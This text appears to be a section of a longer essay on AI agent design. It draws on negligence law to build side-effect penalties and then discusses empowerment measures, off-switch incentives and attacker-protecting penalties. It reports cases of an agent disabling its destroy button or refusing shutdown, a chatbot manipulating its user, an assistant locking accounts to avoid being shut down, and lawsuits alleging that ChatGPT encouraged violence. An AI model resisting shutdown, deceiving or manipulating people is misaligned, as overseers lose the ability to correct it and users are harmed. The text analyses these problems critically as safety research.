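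The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Revill v Newbery* (1995) is a negligence case. William Newbery, aged 76, was sleeping in his allotment shed to protect his tools and belongings when two men tried to break in at two in the morning. Frightened and unable to see out, he fired a shotgun through a hole in the door and hit one of them, Mark Revill, in the arm and chest from about five feet. He had not meant to hit anyone. The trial judge found Revill two-thirds to blame and awarded him £4,033.

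Newbery's lawyers argued that a court should not help someone injured while committing a crime. Lord Justice Evans wrote that a trespassing criminal "is not an outlaw", and the Court of Appeal rejected the argument because it would defeat a burglar's claim no matter how extreme the violence against him was.

The two-thirds figure divides responsibility for an injury that has already happened, so it would be a mistake for a designer to read it as a caring coefficient of one third for burglars. It did not entitle Newbery to take a third of the usual care. He owed the care that was reasonable in the circumstances, which included an intruder at the door and an old man's fear. When somebody may use force on purpose depends on further rules and on the moral theory of liability to defensive harm.

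Trespassers have not always had this much protection. The judgment in *Revill* describes a 1929 case in which a colliery's haulage wheel crushed a four-year-old boy. The field around the wheel was in practice a playground, but the boy counted as a trespasser, so the company had no duty to protect him from injury. Owners then had only to avoid harming trespassers deliberately or recklessly. In 1972 the House of Lords replaced this rule with a duty of ordinary humanity. Parliament replaced that in 1984 with a duty that applies if occupiers know or have reason to know of the danger, know or have reason to believe that someone may come near it, and can reasonably be expected to offer some protection. The oldest rule let a single label decide how much protection a person got, so a four-year-old got no more than an armed burglar.

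American law is still divided on this. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements to summarise the law and try to guide it. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts gives landowners a duty of reasonable care to everyone who enters their land except "flagrant trespassers". Under the 2009 draft, landowners must not injure these trespassers intentionally, wilfully or wantonly, and must take reasonable care of any who are in danger and helpless.

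The draft left it unclear which trespassers count as flagrant. Christie (2011), in *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts' Proposed Treatment of the Liability*, gives the example of a commuter who keeps running across someone's land to catch a train after the owner has objected. He also wonders whether owners could make every trespasser flagrant by putting up a dramatic enough sign. Repeated trespassing looks more flagrant, but it also makes the trespasser's presence easier to foresee, until leaving a hidden danger in their path is reckless.

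According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *FAQ*, the drafters deliberately left the term undefined in the final text so that each state could define it. Henderson observed in *Trespassers on Land* (2009) that most courts had kept the older trespasser rules anyway. ALEC's *Trespasser Responsibility Act*, a model law for states that want to keep those rules, denies trespassers any duty of care outside a few recognised exceptions. The dispute is about how much care wrongdoers should receive. Even the strictest of these rules forbids injuring them on purpose without good justification.

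### Dangerous third parties and accepted risks

English common law is much less protective when someone fails to stop a third person from causing harm. It does not normally impose liability for that failure, as the UK Supreme Court restated in *Robinson*. The police, for instance, owe individual members of the public no general duty to protect them from criminals. There are exceptions for those who created the danger or took on responsibility for the person at risk.

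The best-known American exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon released him. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that if a therapist realises, or by the standards of the profession should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, such as warning the victim or calling the police. The duty arises from the therapist's relationship with the patient, but it is owed to the victim, who may never have met the therapist.

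Consent reduces a person's protection only against the risks they have accepted. Under the British Act of 1984, occupiers owe no duty in respect of risks that the other person has willingly accepted. A climber who accepts the danger of falling rocks has not accepted careless driving in the car park. Likewise, a colleague who lets an agent reformat a document has accepted some ugly headings but not the loss of the text. An agent's principal can't accept a risk on a bystander's behalf, so an instruction to take the shortest route doesn't permit the agent to damage Alice's garden.

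### A penalty without a list

A designer can turn much of this doctrine into a side-effect penalty. For an action a, let

penalty(a) = Σⱼ pⱼ(a) · Lⱼ

The sum runs over everyone, including people the designer did not think of. Lⱼ is the loss that person j might suffer, and pⱼ(a) is how much more likely that loss is if the AI takes action a than if it does nothing. Following *Robinson*, p is the estimate of a careful observer who has made the checks a competent person would make. Anyone the action does not foreseeably endanger has a p of zero and adds nothing to the sum. Everyone else has a caring coefficient of 1, and a risk that someone has accepted does not count.

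The American judge Learned Hand used similar arithmetic for breach of duty in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under his formula, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size.

Suppose an office asks its agent to restart a slow server. The agent can restart it immediately, warn everyone who is logged in and restart it ten minutes later, or wait until two in the morning. The figures in this table are invented. Each cell in the first four rows gives the chance of the loss and the resulting expected loss.

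| | Restart now | Warn, then restart | Restart at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 employees with unsaved work (loss of 5 each) | 10%: 20 | 1%: 2 | 0 |
| A clinic taking bookings through the server (loss of 30) | 20%: 6 | 20%: 6 | 0 |
| An overseas team with a nightly job (loss of 16) | 0 | 0 | 50%: 8 |
| A former contractor using an old account without permission (loss of 4) | 50%: 2 | 5%: 0.2 | 0 |
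| Penalty | 28 | 8.2 | 8 |
| Task reward | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Reward minus penalty | −8 | **10.8** | 4 |

The penalty makes the agent warn people before it restarts the server, instead of restarting it immediately. Skipping the warning would be careless by Hand's formula, because warning people loses the agent 1 point and prevents expected losses of 19.8.

Who is at risk depends on the action. If the designer had listed only the employees and the clinic, the agent would have restarted at night, because that option would have scored 12 and the warning 11, and the overseas team would have had an even chance of losing its work. The same would happen without a list if the agent relied on its own beliefs and had never looked at the schedule of nightly jobs. The estimates therefore need to come from outside the agent, at least during training. The former contractor should not be on the server, but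 protecting him does not disadvantage the office here, because the agent makes the same choice whether or not he counts.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a loss. Cardozo required the invasion of a "legally protected interest", and negligence law mainly covers injury and damage to property. Coworkers who keep losing meeting rooms to a scheduling assistant would have no claim against anyone, although Yang and colleagues would say that the assistant had disempowered them. Tort law therefore helps more in deciding which people an agent should consider than in deciding which of their losses it should count.

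### When the agent can foresee too much

People can't see very far ahead, which gave Cardozo a practical reason for his limit and helps keep the class of protected people manageable. If someone jostles a stranger in a crowd and the stranger drops a bomb, the people at the edge of the crowd cannot blame the person who jostled him. Cardozo wrote that human nature would have to change before courts could demand "prevision so extravagant".

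A more capable AI system may foresee more distant effects, and each improvement adds people to the sum. Suppose it predicts that restarting the server will give ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 points each. The expected loss is 100 points, more than three times the largest penalty in the table, so the agent would prefer to leave the server alone. Andrews compared an act to a stone thrown into a pond, which alters the pond's history for ever. An agent that counted every such effect as a loss would find almost any action unacceptable.

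If the penalty covered only harms that an ordinary person would foresee, the agent could ignore a harm it knew was coming, which no court would accept from a human expert. Another option is to give less weight to remote effects, as Andrews did when he considered distance in time and space and the number of intervening causes. This would keep the sum finite, but it would also discount slow harms such as pollution, which distance does not excuse.

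It seems better to separate what the agent knows from what it has to find out. The agent would count every substantial risk it foresees, however remote, and any risk that a competent person doing the same job would have checked for. It would not have to search for remote effects beyond that. Someone still has to decide what makes a risk substantial, and for risks to large groups the threshold should apply to the group's total, or the million strangers would again be left out. The rule also gives the agent some incentive to avoid learning about risks, and only the requirement to check limits that incentive.

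### Rescue and the choice of baseline

The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so an agent that watches somebody drown incurs no penalty. Similarly, neither English nor American common law imposes a general duty to rescue strangers. Many people find this morally hard to accept. It is less troubling for a side-effect penalty, because the penalty is meant to stop the agent from doing damage, and a designer who wants rescues can reward them separately. The expected-value form that led an agent to turn on the oven for the next cook already rewards helping others.

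The law's exceptions bear on the two conflicting vase examples. A person who has created a danger may have a duty to protect others from it, so the agent that let in the draught might have to close the door again. Someone who takes charge of a thing generally has to look after it, even if it would have perished without them, so the agent that rescued the vase from the conveyor belt could not then throw it away. Courts reach a sensible result in both cases by looking at who created the danger and who took on responsibility. A single baseline doesn't contain that information, though an agent could keep a record of it.

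### Paying before and paying after

Damages are due only after an injury, and only if someone sues and wins. Andrews pointed out that driving recklessly down Broadway is negligent even if the driver misses every car by an inch, but a near miss gives nobody a claim for compensation. A penalty on expected losses applies to near misses too, which makes it a better deterrent if the estimates are good. A court has the advantage of knowing what happened, although, as Lord Hughes noted in *Robinson*, it must judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not whether it turned out wrong.

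Damages also go to the victim. A side-effect penalty lowers the agent's reward but gives Alice nothing for her flowers, so it cannot replace compensation from the agent's owner or developer.

Both arrangements treat harm as a loss that a large enough gain can outweigh. That seems acceptable when the harm is losing unsaved work on a server, but not when it is being shot by a gun rigged behind a door. For such cases, legislators can prohibit the act itself. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun capable of causing serious injury, even if it never fires. The equivalent for an AI agent is a fixed prohibition that no amount of task reward can outweigh.

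### Giving agents legal duties

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and that developers design the agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. Part of the motivation is that an obedient AI system would commit crimes that a human employee might refuse to commit. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should instead hold the people and companies behind AI systems responsible. Since these systems arguably have no intentions, they argue, courts should judge what the systems do by objective standards such as reasonable care.

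Such proposals would give bystanders protection that did not depend on a principal's goodwill. They work best for clear prohibitions. An agent can check fairly reliably whether it is about to use a stolen password, but judges decide what "take reasonable care" requires case by case, after the event. To obey that rule, the agent has to predict what a court would decide, and the penalty above is a crude attempt at that prediction. The answer also varies by place. By Christie's count, at least nine American jurisdictions had dropped the special rules for trespassers, while others kept them. An agent working online might owe an intruder reasonable care in one state and very little in another.

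### Suits by people who never used the chatbot

Courts are now considering whether AI developers owe duties to third parties whom their users harm. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in Connecticut that August. Adams had not been using ChatGPT, but Soelberg had, and the estate alleges that it reinforced his paranoid belief that she was conspiring against him. The suit was the first to connect a chatbot with a homicide rather than a suicide.

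Several later suits concern the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman injured there has sued in federal court (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the shooting has argued against OpenAI's free speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A separate suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a plan for murdering him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

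The outcome may depend largely on whether a court sees the chatbot's part as an act or an omission. If OpenAI merely failed to stop a stranger's crime, the general rule favors it, and the plaintiffs need an exception like the one in *Tarasoff*. A company with a vast number of users is not obviously comparable to a therapist with one patient. If the chatbot encouraged the crime or helped to plan it, the situation is closer to *Robinson*, where the suspect's own choice did not excuse the police because they should have guarded against it. That decision doesn't bind American courts, but they have to resolve the same issue.

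The cases also differ in foreseeability. If the Adams estate's account is right, the conversation was about the person in danger, and she was as easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The victims in Florida were whoever happened to be on campus. They could still be a foreseeable class, like the pedestrians in Huddersfield, but only if the conversations showed that an attack was likely.

The foreseeability penalty would count Adams from the moment her son's messages made violence a real possibility. It would discourage replies that increased the risk to her, since those are actions, but it would not lead the system to warn her, because silence is the baseline. Designers would have to add a duty to warn separately. The drawback of such a duty is that the system would report its own users, many of whom would not have intended to hurt anyone.

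## Whether the principal's own future options should count

The considerate reward normally accounts for the principal only through r₁, which is high once the task is complete, whatever the principal can do afterwards. That would be enough if people always asked for exactly what they wanted and never changed their minds. But an agent's side effects can harm its principal, as when William Baude asked for page numbers and lost his lecture notes.

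Baude's instruction left out something he cared about. Other instructions are right when given but wrong a month later. Keeping the principal's options open offers some protection in both cases, because the agent does not have to know which goal it has missed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the less confident a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour leaving them able to shape their own future. It adds that a system can also narrow a person's future by influencing what they believe and prefer, so counting the situations they could still reach is not enough.

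### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, proposed a test for this in 2020. Take a set S of goals that the human might have. An AI is *non-obstructive* for S if switching it on leaves the human no worse off for any of them:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

V_P(on) is how well the human would do at goal P with the AI switched on, and V_P(off) is how well they would do with it off. The human's behaviour changes with P, but the AI's policy is the same for every P because the AI does not know which goal is the real one. The set of goals can leave some out, as Turner does with torture.

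Turner illustrates the test with a small game. With the AI off, the human chooses between donuts and dogs. With the AI on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the human has no further move. As an invented example, suppose the human's favourite outcome is worth 10 and the other two 2 each. The last column adds an AI that asks the human what they want and then provides it.

| Human's favourite | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI asks first |
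|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Donuts | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Dogs | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Any fixed choice obstructs somebody, but an AI that asks can follow a single policy without obstructing anybody, because the human's answer supplies the missing information. This is why Turner wants AI systems that people can correct. Nobody can confidently write down the human's real goal, but correction still lets the outcome depend on it.

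Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn the idea into a theorem. They ask whether letting an AI continue would leave the human at least as well off as shutting it down, even if the human wanted something else and behaved accordingly. Leaving aside changes that make the human less watchful, this holds for every such change if and only if the AI shuts down when told to and ensures that the human tells it to whenever they would expect to be better off with it shut down.

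An AI needs to do more than guess correctly what the human wants. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it still shuts down when it should. A user who just wants the chatbot to obey would be better off shutting it down.

An assistant can pass the comparison with shutdown by making shutdown worse. Suppose it reorganises a firm's accounts so that only it can read them. The firm is now far better off keeping the assistant than shutting it down. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition they call caution, which requires that the human can always shut the AI down without expecting to fall below a fixed neutral level.

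One objection to non-obstruction, made in a published reply to Turner, is that it rules out useful advice. Imagine a couple who don't yet know whether they want to live in the city or the country. Their current plan would give them 100% of what they could hope for in the city, but only 40% in the country. The AI knows of a plan that would give them 99% in the city and 90% in the country. Telling them would obviously help. But they would then adopt the new plan and lose 1% if they turned out to prefer the city, so a strictly non-obstructive AI can't tell them.

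Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a small margin, such as requiring the AI to preserve 98% of what the human could have attained without it. A margin does not help with another difficulty raised in the same reply. V_P depends on an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, and if that assumption is too generous, an AI can pass the test while leaving people in a position where one ordinary mistake would be disastrous. Turner answers that non-obstruction explains why people want correctable AI and was never meant as a rule for an AI to follow. That is a fair defence of the concept, but a side-effect penalty is such a rule, so its designer still has to deal with the difficulty.

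### An AI that never helps

A more basic objection dates from 2018, when Turner first described attainable utility preservation. That method measures the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for those of humans. A commenter replied that penalising changes in what humans themselves could attain would be a bad idea, because the AI would never help them do anything. If Hᵢ is how well the principal could achieve goal i, the penalty for an action a would be

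Σᵢ | Hᵢ(a) − Hᵢ(∅) |

Because this counts gains too, an agent that fetched its principal a ladder would incur a penalty for every goal that involved the roof.

Counting only decreases solves this part of the problem:

Σᵢ max(0, Hᵢ(∅) − Hᵢ(a))

The agent can now fetch the ladder, teach its principal Spanish or earn them money without any penalty. Turner counted gains because an agent might make itself harder to switch off, and that concern does not apply to a principal who can now reach the roof.

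However, much of what people ask for removes an option. Deleting files means nobody can read them, and signing a lease rules out the other flats. Even buying a train ticket uses money that could have gone on something else. A decreases-only penalty counts all of these as losses, although the principal asked for them.

*AvE* (2020) describes an experiment in which people played a game of landing a spacecraft with an AI copilot, whose reward included a bonus based on the player's empowerment. Players found the game significantly easier when the copilot had a small bonus than when it had none. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, presumably because a landed craft can no longer go anywhere. A copilot that planned further ahead might predict that the fuel would run out, and so land. But planning further ahead does not help when the principal asks an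 AI to delete something permanently.

### One request, three baselines

Whether such a request incurs a penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop owner tells her agent to delete a folder of old customer records. The agent earns 10 points for carrying out the instruction, and its penalty function assigns a value of 60 to her access to the folder. In 90% of cases like this, the owner knows what is in the folder and wants it gone. In the other 10%, she has confused it with another folder.

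If the baseline is the situation before the request, deleting the folder carries a 60-point penalty and the agent refuses. Nothing the owner says changes the penalty, so she can't use the agent to delete it.

If the baseline is the situation after an informed request, an option she has knowingly given up no longer counts. The agent can't be certain that she knew, so it multiplies the 60 points by the 10% chance that she didn't, which gives a penalty of 6. The agent then deletes the folder, and one owner in ten loses records she wanted to keep.

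With a confirmation step, the agent first tells the owner what the folder contains and asks whether to delete it. Suppose that asking carries a 1-point penalty, that owners notice nine in ten of their mistakes when asked, and that they always confirm a request they meant. The agent then deletes the folder in 91% of cases, including the 1% in which the owner fails to notice her mistake.

| Baseline | Task reward | Penalty | Cost of asking | Total if the agent deletes |
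|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 10 | 60 | 0 | −50 |
| After an informed request | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, with a confirmation step | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1 | **7.5** |

A second confirmation would reduce the total to about 7, because so few mistakes are left to catch. The benefit of the first one depends on people reading it. If they clicked "yes" out of habit and it caught only one mistake in ten, the total would be 3.5, which is worse than not asking.

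According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), users gradually stop second-guessing a system that advises them, at a rate that depends on the system's own outputs. An agent should therefore save its questions for actions that are hard to undo. If it can move a folder to a recycle bin for a month, it should probably do so without asking.

A request is informed only if the principal understands what they are giving up and the agent has not manipulated them into it. The principal's satisfaction with the agent is weak evidence that the request was informed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. As in negligence law, consent covers only the losses the person has accepted.

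### Asking to be locked out

Some people ask an agent to close an option so that they can't change their minds. Suppose someone tells their agent at 6 p.m. to lock their betting account until morning, then at midnight tells it to unlock the account. If every new request resets the baseline, the agent will unlock the account, and the lock will have been useless.

At six, this person had what economists call a preference for commitment, which Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) define in *Temptation and Self-Control* as strictly preferring a smaller set of alternatives to a larger set that contains it. For such a person, a penalty on lost options has the wrong sign, because losing the option is the benefit. Toussaert (2018) points out in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* that they may want to lose the option even if they expect to resist the temptation, because resisting is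 unpleasant. Deadlines work similarly, and *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models a deadline as deleting the option to do a task later.

But people also learn things between six and midnight. *Commitment Vs. Flexibility* studies this trade-off in a model of saving where people expect to receive new information about their situation and tastes, which makes flexibility valuable, and to face temptation, which makes commitment valuable. An agent can't always tell from a request which matters more to someone. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that people who foresee temptation will value ways to bind themselves, while those who are mainly uncertain about the future will prefer flexibility. So the agent could ask at six o'clock whether the lock should have a way out.

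If the person declined an option, there is some reason to hold them to that choice. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that users of software for changing their online habits weakened their limits over time while expecting to strengthen them again soon. A gambler who wants their account open "just for tonight" may be making the same mistake.

An AI assistant could be good at enforcing such a lock. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that an assistant, unlike a human, can credibly commit to a plan, provided that the person cannot switch it off. But an agent that its principal can't switch off is much more dangerous than an open betting account. It would be better for the agent to ask the betting company to impose the lock. Then the gambler could switch the agent off at midnight and still be unable to bet.

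The case for honouring a lock is good when the principal chose its terms and it expires in the morning. The case weakens the longer the lock lasts, because something the principal did not foresee is more likely to happen.

### Measuring how much people can do

The three baselines all assess one action at a time. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead consider what people could achieve given how the agent would respond to them. Having a folder deleted then counts as something the principal might be able to achieve. An agent that refused every such request would make this harder or impossible, so obedience adds to the principal's options even when the order removes one. This is the best answer to the objection that a considerate AI would never help.

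The measure starts with a single goal, which is a set of states that would count as success. Person h's capability to attain goal g from state s is

C(h, g, s) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ times the expected value of C in the next state

If everything ends before h attains the goal, C is zero, so C is the probability of success, reduced for delay. The agent calculates it from a model of how h would behave, including any mistakes, if they had goal g. It does not need to know h's actual goal.

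The next step combines all of one person's possible goals into their individual power, in bits:

I(h) = log₂ Σ C(h, g, s)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can attain two goals for certain has 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 · 0.25) = 0 bits.

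Finally, the measure combines everyone's individual power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I(h))

The sum runs over the people, and ξ determines how strongly the result depends on those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, P falls to about 0.7, and if one has all 4, P is slightly below zero. Heitzig and Potham prove that if two people start with 1 bit each and ξ is 1, nothing given to one can make up for taking the other's only bit. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three others would not make up for that loss.

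The last formula combines P over time and across uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to bad cases. The agent is more likely to take higher-scoring actions, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure may have missed something important.

This sum gives the principal no more weight than anyone else. Heitzig and Potham mention a version closer to a side-effect penalty, in which the agent serves its current principal but may not take actions expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. Both versions depend on how someone divides up the goals. If the list contains twenty ways of betting one's savings and only one way of keeping them, betting them counts for far more than keeping them. One remedy Heitzig and Potham suggest is to derive the goals from the possible states of the world instead of listing them separately.

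Keeping the betting account closed until morning is a possible goal, and someone who is likely to give in at midnight can attain it only with outside help. If the agent's model of the person includes this weakness, the betting lock increases their capability to reach that goal and reduces their capability to place a bet. But the measure has no term for the unpleasantness of resisting temptation, so it would undervalue the lock for the people Toussaert has in mind.

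### How often to ask

Heitzig and Potham derive from this measure how often an agent should ask for confirmation. A person wants the agent to do either A or B, and at each step gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The agent acts after an order and k − 1 matching confirmations. If the answers don't match, the person starts again. Their capability to get what they want is then

γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

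With γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, this comes to 0.891 if the agent obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. So the agent asks once and then obeys. More questions would catch a few more errors, but take time and give the person more chances to reject a correct order by mistake.

This example assumes that the agent counts only the person's current power. An agent that also counted their future power would have another reason to delay an irreversible action, because the person keeps the choice for as long as the agent waits. It might therefore ask more often than the person would like.

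Heitzig and Potham also prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent scores at least as well on this measure if it commits in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. For example, the shop owner benefits from knowing that the agent will ask exactly once before it deletes anything.

### The button that destroys the agent

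Their result about off switches is less reassuring. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it. The agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person one extra bit, because they can choose whether to press it. In a simulation with these numbers and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent enables the pause button if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven steps. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it.

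If the person destroys the agent, they lose 10 bits of help and the 1 bit from the pause button in every later step. With this discount factor, the later steps together count as about 100 steps, so the loss is around 1,100 bits. The button provides only 1 bit per step, so the agent leaves it working only if the chance that the person will press it is below roughly 1 in 1,100 per step. Pausing is more acceptable because the person can undo it.

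So the agent can disable the button without any desire to survive, because it is protecting the principal's options and many of those depend on the agent. This incentive grows as the agent becomes more useful. If its help were worth 50 bits instead of 10, then by Heitzig and Potham's approximation it would allow pausing only if the person paused it in less than about one step in fifty.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such an agent will sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the agent refuses only when refusing increases human power according to its measure. But a person who wants to destroy an AI may well have discovered that its measure, or its model of the world, is wrong, and the agent would rely on the same error when deciding whether to let them. Agents that greatly overestimate their own usefulness would therefore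 be especially hard to get rid of, though they are the ones that most need to be removed.

Another prediction is that the agent might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would lead them to coordinate badly. This makes the problem worse because misled people are less likely to notice when they should stop the agent.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that it may break down or become corrupted, mainly so that people do not come to depend on it too much. This might also make the agent value the destroy button more. But the outcome would still depend on the probability of corruption that somebody chose, and a person's ability to stop an AI should not depend on a number like that.

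It is safer to leave control over the agent out of the calculation. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to fixed constraints, one of which is that the agent shuts down when told to. Their other two constraints, vigilance and caution, are difficult to apply because they refer to what the human really values, and a designer who knew that would have little need for the human's instructions. The designer can apply the shutdown constraint without knowing what the principal will want next year, but has to specify what counts as shutting down, which can be complicated for a system that runs a power grid or has delegated work to other agents.

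## What goes wrong when the penalty protects an attacker

When an agent closes a security hole, anyone exploiting it is worse off. A penalty that counts everyone's losses includes the attacker's, so an agent designed to be considerate may leave the hole open.

Take an invented example. An agent finds a hole in a server and can either patch it or leave it. If it leaves the hole, an attacker can expect 6 points and the server's owner 2. If it patches the hole, the attacker gets 0 and the owner 10. The initial state has the same values as leaving the hole. The two parties weigh equally, with a probability of one half each, and for now patching earns no task reward. These are the scores under the three forms of the reward that Alamdari and colleagues propose:

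| | Attacker | Owner | Expected value | Worst case | Decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the hole | 6 | 2 | 4 | **2** | **4** |
| Patch it | 0 | 10 | **5** | 0 | 1 |

Under the expected-value form, the agent patches the hole, because the owner gains 8 and the attacker loses only 6. This is the right choice, but it depends on the attack hurting the owner more than it helps the attacker. If the attacker's stake rises to 9, leaving the hole scores 5.5 and patching it scores 5, so the agent leaves it. The agent also leaves it if a second attacker with 6 points at stake joins the first, since the average over the three parties is then 4.7 with the hole and 3.3 without it. Many attacks do hurt the victim more than they help the attacker. But someone who steals money gains about as much as the owner loses, and if the thief is poorer, the money may add more to the thief's welfare than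 to the owner's.

The worst-case form considers only whoever ends up with the least. That is the attacker, with 0, if the agent patches the hole, and the owner, with 2, if it doesn't, so the agent leaves the hole unpatched. It would do so even if the patch were worth 10,000 to the owner. Any attacker whose probability of existing is above zero, even 1%, blocks the patch as effectively as one who certainly exists. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this form for avoiding rare disasters, but here the disaster it avoids is the attacker's loss.

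The decreases-only form caps each party's value at its initial level, so the attacker's loss of 6 counts in full while the owner's improvement from 2 to 10 counts for nothing. Leaving the hole open therefore scores 4, and closing it scores 1. Even if the attacker stood to lose only a tenth of a point, the penalty could be enough to keep the hole open.

The penalty can protect an attacker who has not broken in yet, because a value function looks ahead and a hole the attacker is about to find already has value to them. But if someone had switched the agent on a week earlier, when the server had no hole, the initial values would have been about 0 and 10 and the agent would have patched the hole. It is hard to see why the attacker's protection should depend on when the agent was switched on.

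Replacing the initial state with an inaction baseline does not help, because the attack goes ahead if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues intend their baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not it is good, so bad outcomes that the agent did not cause don't count as its side effects. This is sensible for deciding whether to blame the agent for the attack, but it also makes the attacker's gains part of the baseline.

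The problem is worse for an agent whose job is to keep attackers out. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing is not a safe baseline for a system in continuous control, such as one driving a car on a motorway. An agent that blocks break-in attempts all day is in a similar position. Each time it blocks one, it leaves an attacker worse off than if it had done nothing, so it incurs a penalty for doing its job.

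### Conflicts with a fixed total

In the example, patching raises the total from 8 points to 10. In a *constant-sum* conflict, the parties' values always add up to the same number. Suppose that leaving the hole gives the attacker 6 and the owner 4, while patching still gives them 0 and 10. With equal weights, the expected-value form now gives both actions a score of 5, and it scores every other outcome of such a conflict the same. The worst-case form favours the outcome that divides the total most evenly, such as letting the attacker keep half.

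Under the decreases-only form, leaving the hole scores higher than fixing it, 5 to 2. More generally, any change to the outcome of a constant-sum conflict leaves one side worse off, and the other side's gain does not count, so every change scores lower than no change. More accurate predictions of effects cannot fix this, because every such change does reduce someone's prospects.

Protecting options instead of welfare does not help either. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos defines a player's power as how well the player could do, averaged over the goals they might have, by responding optimally to what everyone else is doing. In a constant-sum game, the players' power adds up to at least the fixed total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where everyone is already responding optimally to everyone else. Otherwise the sum is higher, because a player's mistake gives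 the others an opportunity without reducing what that player could have achieved.

Suppose 10 points are at stake, the owner has left the server unlocked, and the attacker has not tried to get in. The owner's power is 10, because they can have all the points as long as the attacker does nothing. The attacker's power is 6, because they could take that many while the server is unlocked. If an agent locks the server, the owner's power stays at 10 and the attacker's drops to 0. A penalty on lost options would therefore count 6 points against the lock and nothing in its favour. As Stavrianos remarks, playing better leaves your own power unchanged and reduces your opponents'.

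One reader found the theorem rather obvious, but Alex Turner, who supervised the project, at first expected the sum to be constant in every case. That would have made the lock look neutral.

Few real conflicts are constant-sum. For example, the attacker and the owner may both want the server to keep running, and an agent can protect that shared interest without taking sides. But the more directly their interests conflict, the less an agent can help one without incurring a penalty for harming the other.

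### Why defenders need power

Attainable utility preservation avoids part of this problem because it measures only the agent's own abilities, so the penalty does not include the attacker's losses. But defence often requires power, and the method is supposed to prevent disasters by stopping agents with bad goals from gaining power. Turner concedes that it also impedes well-meaning agents. In Turner's example, an agent meant to secure the future single-handedly would need enough power to stop hostile AI systems early on, and the penalty would probably prevent it from acquiring that power.

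Patching one security hole would probably incur only a small penalty. But during a serious break-in, a defender may have to take over the firewall, reset passwords and disconnect machines, all of which give it new abilities.

Turner replies that such agents can still do useful work. The task reward gives them some information about what people want, and people can switch off an agent that has not gained power over them. This is a good answer for ordinary tasks, but a weaker one when the agent is fighting an attacker whose tools have no such penalty. A designer might reasonably accept this disadvantage, since an agent that can seize a whole network to defend it can also seize it for other reasons.

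### Giving the attacker less weight

The obvious fix is to set the attacker's caring coefficient to zero. If the owner then gets the full weight, the agent patches under both the expected-value and worst-case forms, by 10 to 2. But this assumes that the agent knows who the attacker is, and often it won't.

Under the decreases-only form, however, both actions score 2, because the owner's gain still does not count. Only the task reward can then favour patching. That is enough if someone has asked for a patch, but if the agent finds the hole while doing something else, and patching takes even one extra step, it will leave the hole open.

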